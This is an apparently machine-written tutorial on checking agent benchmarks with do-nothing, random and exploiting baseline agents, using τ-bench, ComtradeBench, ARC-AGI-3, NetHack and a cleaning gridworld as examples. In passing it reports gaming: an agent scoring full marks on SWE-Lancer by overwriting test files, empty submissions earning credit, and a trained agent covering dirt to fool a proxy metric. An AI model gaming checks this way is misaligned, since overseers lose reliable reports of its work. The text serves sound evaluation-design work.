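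## Do-nothing and random agents on task-completion benchmarks

Many benchmarks for language-model agents set a practical job, such as changing a flight booking or editing a website. The agent works inside a simulated system, and the grader then looks at the state of that system at the end. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policy, and can change a database of bookings or orders. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, an agent passes a task if two things are true:

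pass = (final database = reference database) and (replies contain any required text)

The reference database is what the original would become after the correct actions. This kind of grading lets an agent take any route to the right result. It also catches errors well. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded τ-bench runs through the official grader. A successful run scored 1. When they corrupted one change to the database, or replaced the required answer with a wrong one, the score fell to 0.

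The problem arises when the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged. The reference database then matches the starting one, and if the task also has no required text, both conditions are met before the agent does anything. A no-op agent, usually called a do-nothing agent on these benchmarks, passes every such task.

### A refund the agent should refuse

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuse. Refusing leaves the database unchanged and the task has no required text, so an agent that exits immediately passes. An agent also passes if it crashes, refuses every request, or promises the refund but never issues it.

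The task is useful for catching an agent that wrongly pays out, which is an expensive mistake for an airline. But it can't distinguish a correct refusal from no response.

The do-nothing agent passes only 6% of the retail tasks, compared with 38% of the airline tasks. Both sets use the same grader, so the gap comes from the mix of tasks. Zhu and colleagues' spamming agent, which outputs the whole database, passes a few more tasks, and its pass rates of 40% in airline and 9.6% in retail are therefore τ-bench's floor.

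A floor this high makes the airline score hard to interpret. The agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. If it passed a fraction a of the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, and a fraction b of the others, then

0.38a + 0.62b = 0.35

At one extreme, a is 0 and b is 56%, so the agent completes over half of the tasks that require action but always makes a change when it shouldn't. At the other, a is 92% and b is 0, so it completes none of the tasks that require action. Both agents would get the same total score.

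Repeating the tasks makes the comparison worse. τ-bench also measures reliability with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of k attempts. For most agents this share falls as k grows, because they sometimes fail tasks they have passed before. The do-nothing agent gets the same result on every attempt, so it scores 38% for every k and its lead over the GPT-4o agent can't shrink.

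Zhang and colleagues found a slightly lower figure for retail, with an empty run receiving full marks on 5 of the 115 tasks, or 4.3%, whereas 6% would be about seven tasks. Both papers count tasks that require neither a database change nor any text, so the definition can't explain the difference. A revision of the task list between the two checks could explain it, since correcting two tasks would be enough. The floor applies only to the version of the task list on which it was measured, so anyone using a later version of τ-bench needs to run the do-nothing agent again.

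### What the checklist asks of benchmark builders

Zhu and colleagues turned problems like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on 17 widely used benchmarks and on earlier reports of faults. It has three parts, covering task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Several items bear directly on trivial agents:

- If the grader looks for a piece of text, the text should be hard to guess.
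- If the grader compares states, the reference state should be complex enough that random or trivial changes are unlikely to match it.
- The grader should also check parts of the system that the task doesn't involve, in case the agent has altered them.
- An automatic solver should be able to complete every task.
- The published results should include a non-AI baseline, such as human experts, and a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

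The solver has the same role as the competent person in the basic test.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and credited only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, with reporting results for a trivial agent. That agent was a search engine, and calling it trivial is generous because a search engine does respond to the question.

The checklist can also miss a problem that helped to motivate it. Zhu and colleagues introduce τ-bench's refund problem as a failure of task validity, but in their detailed assessment τ-bench meets all ten task-validity items, and the problem appears under outcome validity, as a reference answer that is too easy to match. A builder who checked only task validity would have found nothing wrong, but running a do-nothing agent would have exposed the problem.

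The paper ends with a model report on BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. The report says that a do-nothing agent scored 0%, "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation". That conclusion is too strong, because the report also states that 11.65% of the reference queries in a checked sample were wrong, and a do-nothing agent can't reveal such errors.

A do-nothing agent also can't reveal that a benchmark is vulnerable to deliberate tampering, because it never touches the files. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files, without doing any of the jobs.

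### Credit for empty submissions

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, has a weakness similar to τ-bench's. The right answer to some of its questions is "N/A", and the language model judge accepts an empty reply as equivalent, so a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of the tasks. That score is small, but it is close to the gap between many neighbouring leaderboard entries.

In ComtradeBench, an agent has to fetch pages of trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with a description and a log. The original grader awards 100 points under six headings, including correctness, completeness and efficiency. Zhang and colleagues submitted an empty file with a tidy description and log, and it scored 0.648 out of 1 because the grader gives points for presentation.

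Under the correctness heading, the grader compares the number of rows in the file with the number the agent reports submitting, so an empty file matches a stated count of zero. The grader never compares the records with the true ones. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file.

Real agents submit empty files too. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times on a task where it had to manage the whole job itself. In 16 runs, it repeatedly requested page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1, gave up, and submitted a correctly formatted file with no rows. On the same task, Llama-3.3-70B submitted nothing correct in any of five runs, but the original grader gave it an average score of 0.523, which a reader would probably take for partial success.

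ComtradeBench also failed a different control. On its published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The script does the task, so it isn't a trivial agent. But the software around each model already handled failed requests, duplicates and the final submission, so the model had little left to do. Replacing the model with a fixed script is a useful control for any claim about the model, just as a trivial reward is for claims about the reward.

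Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, measure this kind of distortion as a gap:

gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

One audit examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. Where both scores were available, the gap between the score a run received and the score it would otherwise have earned ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. A gap of 1.00 means that a run received full marks when it should have received none. According to the audit, a faulty scoring path can inflate a score even when the agent has no strategy, and an empty submission is the plainest example. The audit's method requires recordings of agents at work, whereas benchmark builders can run a do-nothing agent before they test any model.

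### Revising criteria that random play passed

On CogArena, the set of ten browser-based psychology experiments, a trivial agent helped to correct the scoring. Fernandez and colleagues ran their random key-presser on an early version and found that it passed some of the behavioural signatures too easily. They changed four of them:

- One experiment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide each round whether to cooperate. The original signature required only that the agent cooperate some of the time, which random play always does. The new one requires it to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated.
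- In Tiny Alchemy, players combine elements to discover new ones. One signature was meant to detect a preference for elements with many uses, but random play produced the same pattern by chance. The researchers dropped it.
- Two other Tiny Alchemy signatures measure how often combinations succeed and how rarely the player repeats one. To pass, an agent now has to exceed the highest level expected from random play.

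Under the revised criteria, the random agent passed each signature in fewer than half of its sessions. The table shows the resulting floor for seven tasks next to the four main models' average overall scores, which exclude sessions with too little data to judge.

| Task | Random agent, signatures (0 to 1) | Random agent, overall (0 to 100) | Models, overall, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Alchemy | 0.000 | 25.4 | 54.8 to 78.3 |
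| Phishing detection | 0.159 | 25.0 | 54.9 to 74.6 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.191 | 37.8 | 53.6 to 94.9 |
| Repeated games | 0.217 | 40.9 | 41.4 to 60.0 |
| Visual recognition | 0.331 | 31.6 | 33.8 to 37.0 |
| Random dot motion | 0.335 | 32.6 | 21.2 to 49.0 |
| Effort foraging | 0.186 | 32.6 | 24.9 to 30.2 |

The random agent's score of zero on Tiny Alchemy is weaker evidence for the benchmark than it seems, because the researchers used random play to set the pass marks. The random agent also made only 80 attempts per session, while the models could make up to 200.

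Across all ten tasks, the random agent's overall score averages 31.3. Fernandez and colleagues attribute its 0.184 on signatures to tests that reach statistical significance by chance, but their results table suggests that these tests account for the smaller part of the score. The random agent fully passed a signature in 15 of 384 testable cases (4%), which would contribute only about 0.04. Most of the rest must come from half marks, which the scoring awards when an effect points in the right direction without reaching significance, as often happens with random data. When the researchers tried a rule based on effect size, the random agent's average fell to 0.072, and the gap between it and the models hardly changed (0.285 compared with 0.306).

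The overall floor also depends on the weights. Two tasks, including the moral dilemmas, have no accuracy score, so completion counts for 23% of their total instead of 15%. This alone adds 8 points for the random agent.

All four models scored below the floor in effort foraging, where the player harvests from a patch that yields less and less and must decide when to move on. The models almost never left the patch, so they matched the best decision less often than random choice did and earned less. Three models also scored below the floor in random dot motion, where the player judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. The set-up is a likely cause there, because the models saw one screenshot at a time and a single screenshot contains no motion. A score below the floor is therefore worth investigating before treating it as a lack of ability.

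### Screening games against random play

The ARC Prize Foundation made the test a step in producing the benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark consists of small turn-based games, each with several levels, on a 64 × 64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal.

Each game was tested with automated runs of random play. The first run lasted up to 50,000 steps and checked that no level could be won by accident. The second lasted 1,000,000 steps, and every level after the introductory one had to remain unbeaten. A third run of the same length covered all the levels and also checked for crashes and other bugs.

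Even a million steps without a win does not show that random play can't beat a level. If each attempt takes 100 steps, the run contains 10,000 attempts. A level that random play wins once in 10,000 attempts on average would still go unbeaten in about 37% of such runs, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The developers therefore also calculated the chance of winning. Their software maps a level as a graph, with a node for each state of the game and a link for each action that leads from one state to another. If two sequences of actions lead to the same state, it merges them. For a random agent that picks every action with equal probability,

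chance of winning from a state = average chance over the states its actions lead to

with a value of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Some levels have too many states to map completely, but the software can still put bounds on the answer. One way to get such bounds is to count every unexplored state first as a loss and then as a win.

A level was acceptable if a random policy would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. In a hypothetical level with five possible keys, only one key is right at each step and any mistake loses the game. If winning takes five steps, a random agent succeeds once in 5⁵ = 3,125 attempts, which is too often. If winning takes six steps, it succeeds once in 5⁶ = 15,625 attempts, so the level is acceptable.

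Introductory levels are an exception, because they exist to teach the controls and the designers accept that a random agent will sometimes win one. The chance of it winning the first level of the game ls20 is exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the threshold. Such wins have little effect on the score, because the first level of a five-level game is worth only 1/15 of the total. Even if every lucky win earned full credit, they would add only 1/355 × 1/15, or about 0.02%, to a random agent's expected score on that game. Keeping this contribution small mattered at the benchmark's release, when the four frontier models on its leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Models have since scored far higher, so 0.02% now makes little difference.

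Screening against random play doesn't rule out systematic search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests a program on preview versions of the games. The program tracks the states it has visited and favours actions it hasn't tried. It solved the first level of a game called vc33 in a median of 9 steps and the second in 7. The second level of another game, ls20, took about 3,200 steps.

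ARC-AGI-3 deals with search through its scoring. The credit for a level is roughly

(human's number of actions / agent's number of actions)²

so an agent that needs five times as many actions as the human reference gets 4%. The official evaluation also stops an agent once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. A search that takes 3,200 steps would finish in time only if people typically needed at least 640.

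## Deciding whether a metric passes, and repairing one that fails

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had a numerical rule for random play: at most one win in 10,000 attempts. Most metrics come with no such rule, and a researcher who looks at the scores first can usually find a reason to call the gap big enough. It is safer to settle the rule before running anything. A workable procedure has five steps:

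1. Write down the intended objective in a sentence or two, with some examples of failure.
2. Choose the trivial agents, their settings and the rule for passing.
3. Run the trivial agents and a competent reference, such as a skilled person, for enough episodes.
4. Estimate the gap between the reference and the best trivial agent, with an interval.
5. Score several agents whose order of quality is already clear, and check that the metric ranks them in that order.

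Stating the objective first prevents later arguments about the metric. If the objective is to win points at tennis, nobody can defend a metric that gives full marks for never serving.

### How often a competent episode wins

The obvious measure of the gap, the difference between two averages, can be misleading. Patterson and colleagues show a case in which DQN agents take an average of about 425 steps to reach a goal, but an agent picked at random will most likely need about 500, and some need only 250.

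A useful addition is the probability that a randomly chosen competent episode outscores a randomly chosen trivial one, with ties counting half:

probability = (pairs won by the competent episode + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the competent player always wins, and 0.5 means the metric doesn't separate the two. Suppose a random agent scores 0, 3, 5, 9 and 13 in five episodes, and a person scores 9, 12, 14, 15 and 20 (invented figures).

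| Person's score | Random episodes beaten | Ties | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 14 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The total is 22.5 out of 25 pairs, so the probability is 0.90.

Now suppose the person scores 1, 2, 2, 3 and 492, and the random agent scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The averages are 100 and 3, but the probability is only 11/25, or 0.44. Whether this metric should fail depends on the objective. If one spectacular success is worth any number of poor attempts, the average is the better measure. The probability also ignores the size of each win, so it is 1 even for a person who always wins by a single point. Reporting both numbers avoids most of these problems.

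Five episodes are too few to settle much. To get a standard error, the researcher works out the share of trivial episodes that each competent episode beats, and the share of competent episodes that beat each trivial one. In the first example, these shares have variances of 0.02 and 0.03:

standard error = √(0.02/5 + 0.03/5) = 0.10

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 0.70 to the maximum of 1, and the formula is unreliable with so little data. With 100 episodes each and the same variances, the interval would be 0.86 to 0.94. If the rule is that a metric passes when the whole interval lies above 0.8 and fails when the whole interval lies below 0.8, this metric passes with 100 episodes and remains undecided with five. The rule should also set how many times the researcher may add episodes, because stopping at the first favourable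 result makes a pass by chance more likely.

Some contests use far more episodes. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition for agents that play NetHack, a dungeon game. Each entry played 512 episodes during development and 4,096 in the final, an increase that makes the standard error of an average score almost three times smaller. Scores were heavy-tailed and depended strongly on the starting character, so using this many episodes was probably sensible.

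On task-completion benchmarks, each task needs repeated runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran each of five agent configurations five times on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between passing, partial credit and failing from run to run.

More runs reduce chance variation, but they don't fix a faulty environment. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a medical benchmark whose software returns a message to the agent saying that a patient's record has been updated, although no code performs the update. The grader then treats this message as evidence of the update. This happens on every run, so a thousand episodes would only narrow the interval around a score that doesn't measure whether any record changed.

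For the last step, researchers need pairs of agents whose difference in quality nobody disputes. One way to make them is to replace a quarter, half and then all of a competent agent's actions with random ones. In most tasks, a sound metric's score should fall each time. Two competent agents are a poorer choice. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a video game competition in which different programs were best at different games, so if a metric reversed the expected order of two of them in one game, that would be weak evidence against the metric.

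### What subtracting the floor assumes

When a metric fails, researchers can subtract the floor, drop the faulty tasks, add conditions for passing, or replace the metric.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and a do-nothing agent passes 19 of them, the same 38% floor as τ-bench's airline tasks. Another agent passes 25. Subtracting the floor gives

(25 − 19) / (50 − 19) = 6/31, or about 19%

This assumes the agent passed all 19 tasks that require no action. But as with τ-bench, the total doesn't show which tasks the agent passed. It may have completed as few as 6 of the other 31 (agent A) or as many as 25 (agent B).

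| | Do-nothing agent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, of 31 tasks that need action | 0 | 6 | 25 |
| Passed, of 19 tasks that need no action | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Original score | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Score with the floor subtracted | 0% | 19% | 19% |
| Score with the 19 tasks dropped | 0% | 19% | 81% |

The adjusted score can be negative. An agent that completes 15 of the 31 real tasks but only 2 of the other 19 gets (17 − 19)/31, or about −6%. Subtraction is useful for showing that a headline score overstates what an agent can do, but to rank agents, a researcher needs each agent's result on every task.

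For games with numerical scores, Bellemare and colleagues propose avoiding subtraction and instead counting the share of games in which a method beats every trivial policy. This keeps one game from dominating the result, but a narrow win counts as much as a huge one.

### Dropping tasks and adding conditions

Dropping the 19 tasks is simple and makes the do-nothing agent score zero. It is the right choice if the tasks are broken. But if they test whether an agent refuses improper requests, dropping them removes the only evidence of that. Agent B gets 81% while making a forbidden change whenever it can.

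A smaller benchmark is also less precise. If an agent passes 16 of the remaining 31 tasks, its score is 52%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 68%.

The benchmark can keep the refusal tasks if the grader adds conditions for passing them. For example, it could require the agent to look up the booking and explain why a refund isn't possible. That stops the do-nothing agent, but a script that looks up every booking and sends the same refusal would still pass. It is better to pair each refusal task with an almost identical request that the agent should grant, and give credit only when the agent gets both right. The script then passes no pairs, and an agent that chooses at random between refusing and granting passes a quarter of them on average. Every added condition needs a new trivial agent, written to meet the condition without doing the task.

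Researchers can also apply conditions after a benchmark has produced its scores. Sediqin and colleagues check whether the original grader reproduces the score, whether the agent actually worked out its answer, whether its final report was true, and whether repeated runs agree. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. The other 65 weren't all undeserved, because a pass also counts as untrusted if the grader can't run again offline.

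### Replacing the score in NetHack

Replacing a metric is the most disruptive repair, because new results can't be compared with earlier ones and the new metric has to go through the whole procedure. Researchers thought it was worth doing for NetHack, a game in which the player has to descend more than 50 levels of a randomly generated dungeon, fetch an amulet and carry it back out. Death ends the game permanently.

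NetHack's score rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper, among other things. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the version that most researchers use, calls the score a sensible proxy for incremental progress but says that maximizing it is probably not enough to win. Score is only loosely related to winning. According to Hambro and colleagues, a player can win with 12,200 points, while winning games average 6.98 million, and some experts try to win with as few points as possible.

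The 2021 competition ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. Nobody won a game, so the median decided the ranking. Some agents stayed on the top levels, where weak characters are safer, though this probably contributed to the large number of agents that starved. Others saved time by ending an episode once they had enough points. The best program's median was 5,300. As a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, it scored over 30,000 in one in 20 games. That is more than twice the minimum for a win, yet no entry came close to winning.

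Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a benchmark of six game environments for language models, therefore built a new measure from recorded human games. For each game, they noted the dungeon levels and experience levels that the player reached, and whether the player won. (Experience level reflects how strong the character has become.) They then calculated the share of players who went on to win after reaching each level:

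progression = the higher of (chance of winning after reaching this dungeon level) and (chance of winning after reaching this experience level)

They set level 1 to 0% and a win to 100%. Each chance can be approximated by hand, because nearly every winner passes through the early levels:

chance of winning after reaching a level ≈ overall share of wins / share of games that reach the level

*diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) cites public statistics in which about 0.96% of games in January 2024 ended in a win. At that rate, a level that half of all games reach is worth about 2%, and one that only 4% reach is worth 24%. BALROG's values come from a different set of games, so these figures only show how the scale works.

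A do-nothing agent never leaves level 1, so it scores 0%. That score alone doesn't show that the metric works, because most of the language models in BALROG's first text-only results scored no better. Seven of the 13 averaged exactly 0%, and the best averaged 1.57%.

It has since become more informative. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a library of ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. Average progression rose from 0.69% to 1.98%, and the average game score rose from 84 to 318. Cupiał and colleagues report both measures because score doesn't always match winning, but they train their agents on changes in the score, which gives feedback far more often.

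*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best single run of 25.7%, and a best of 40.8% when an agent could play five games in a row and consult its records of earlier ones. A score of 25.7% means the agent reached a point from which about a quarter of human players went on to win. The agent's own chance of winning could be much lower, because people who get that deep usually have a strong character and good equipment, whereas an agent might just have run down the stairs. The measure takes the higher of its two values, so a weak character still gets full credit for depth.

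This suggests testing the new measure with a program that looks for the next staircase and ignores everything else. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) notes that the winning program of 2021 instead stayed on the first level until it reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. If the staircase program got a progression score similar to the winner's, the measure would be rewarding haste as much as skill.

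Text adventures have a similar problem, because their designers awarded points for exploration and cleverness. *TextQuests* (2025) replaces the built-in score with checkpoints along the path to finishing the game. In two of its games, *Moonmist* and *Witness*, a player can reach 100% progress without the maximum score.

### Using score gaps to judge games

The gap between strong and weak players can also be a metric itself. In *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles*, Nielsen, Barros and colleagues (2015) wanted a way to judge computer-generated games. They hypothesized that a well-designed game rewards skill, so better players should do much better than worse ones.

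They ran seven programs on 18 games designed by people, 146 versions with randomly altered rules, and 65 randomly generated games. They had already removed unplayable games, including those in which no program ever scored. The table shows win rates for four of the programs. Explorer favours places it hasn't visited, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) tries out many possible sequences of moves before choosing a move.

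| Program | Designed games | Altered games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 44.7% | 30.6% | 25.7% |
| MCTS | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.7% |
| Random agent | 5.6% | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| No-op agent | 5.6% | 9.6% | 18.5% |

Explorer's lead over the random agent falls from 39 percentage points in the designed games to 20 in the altered ones and 5 in the random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Part of this drop may come from Explorer's design, since Nielsen and colleagues built it for arcade games of this kind. MCTS is more general, and its leads are 19, 4 and 7 points. Its lead is still clearly largest in the designed games, but it is slightly larger in the random games than in the altered ones.

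The choice of measure also matters. With scores scaled from 0 to 1 within each game, Explorer leads the better trivial agent by 0.55 in the designed games and 0.58 in the altered ones, so by score alone the altered games look at least as good as the designed ones.

In a follow-up, *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, the same researchers used the gap as a target. An evolutionary algorithm altered the rules of games and kept those with the largest difference between a strong program called DeepSearch and a no-op agent. They measured relative differences, for which they suggest the formula

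relative difference = |a − b| / max(a, b)

where a and b are the two programs' scores or win rates. The algorithm also favoured games that a player could both win and lose, and that took at least 50 time steps to win.

Of 54 evolved games, 46 reached at least a near-perfect value, but Nielsen and colleagues judged none to be of reasonably high quality. In some, the player could walk through walls or enemies did no harm. In others, the result depended partly or entirely on luck, which the gap was supposed to rule out. The researchers attributed this to having only six plays per program.

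A calculation supports them. Suppose anyone who plays a game has a 20% chance of winning, whatever they do. The chance that DeepSearch wins at least one of its six plays and the no-op agent wins none is

(1 − 0.8⁶) × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.19

so nearly one such game in five would show the maximum difference in wins. An algorithm that searches through many games and keeps the best will collect these. The formula also reaches its maximum whenever the no-op agent gets zero and DeepSearch gets anything at all, so it can't distinguish a deep game from a trivial one.

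*General Video Game AI* (2018), a survey of this research, describes a stricter version with three players:

value = the smaller of (strong − medium) and (medium − weak)

A game now has to separate all three players in the right order, so a large gap at one end isn't enough. The survey also mentions that some games chosen partly for their gaps over a random agent had lost their main challenge.

### Policies written to exploit the metric

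The gap worked reasonably well on existing games but badly once an algorithm tried to maximize it. The same can happen to a metric that passes every test with trivial agents. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy metric counts the cells other than the bin that don't look dirty to a sensor. The true objective counts the pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

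Osei wrote two policies by hand, one that always covers dirt and one that always delivers it, and ran them on 20 random layouts. The no-op row below is calculated from the 20 cells that are clean at the start and the maximum of 24.

| Policy | Proxy metric | Proxy with the floor subtracted | Dirt delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Honest | 23.9 | 98% | 3.6 |
| Exploiting | 24.0 | 100% | 0 |

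The exploiting policy shows that subtracting the floor did not produce an excellent metric, though a researcher with only the first two rows would conclude that it had. The exploiting policy got the maximum in every layout, so the honest policy could at best tie with it, and the probability that an honest episode outscores an exploiting one is at most 0.5.

Osei then trained a DQN agent on the proxy, with a small extra reward for approaching dirt. After 500 episodes the agent had learned on its own to exploit the rug, scoring 23 on the proxy and delivering nothing.

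To repair the reward, Osei subtracted a penalty for each piece of dirt that the robot covered or was still carrying at the end. The new agent also scored 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. The penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement, because this agent also trained for 800 episodes and learned from recordings of the honest policy. Both agents used a single layout.

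In this grid, the penalty is exactly the right size:

gain in the proxy = dirt delivered + dirt covered + dirt still in the robot

The equation holds because there are only three ways to make a cell stop looking dirty. Designers rarely have a complete list of such ways outside a small simulation.

That is a reason to test in stages. The random and no-op agents come first because they take little effort to run, and if a no-op agent can already beat the metric, there is no point in searching for clever exploits. But these agents rarely find an exploit that requires several particular steps in a row.

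Next, the researcher writes policies by hand that exploit the metric, looking for the easiest way to raise each part of it. For the household robot that has to put dishes away, one such policy sweeps them all onto the floor. These policies are useful again after a repair, since the new metric has to rank the policy that does the task as intended above all of them.

The last stage is to train an agent on the metric and see what it does, because it may find exploits that nobody thought of. If measuring the objective on every episode is impractical, people can watch a small sample. If at least half of an agent's high-scoring episodes are genuine, the chance that ten picked at random are all exploits is at most 1 in 1,024, so ten exploits out of ten are enough to reject the metric. Ten genuine episodes are weaker evidence, because a stronger agent may find an exploit that this one missed, so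 researchers need to repeat this stage when they start using the metric on stronger agents.
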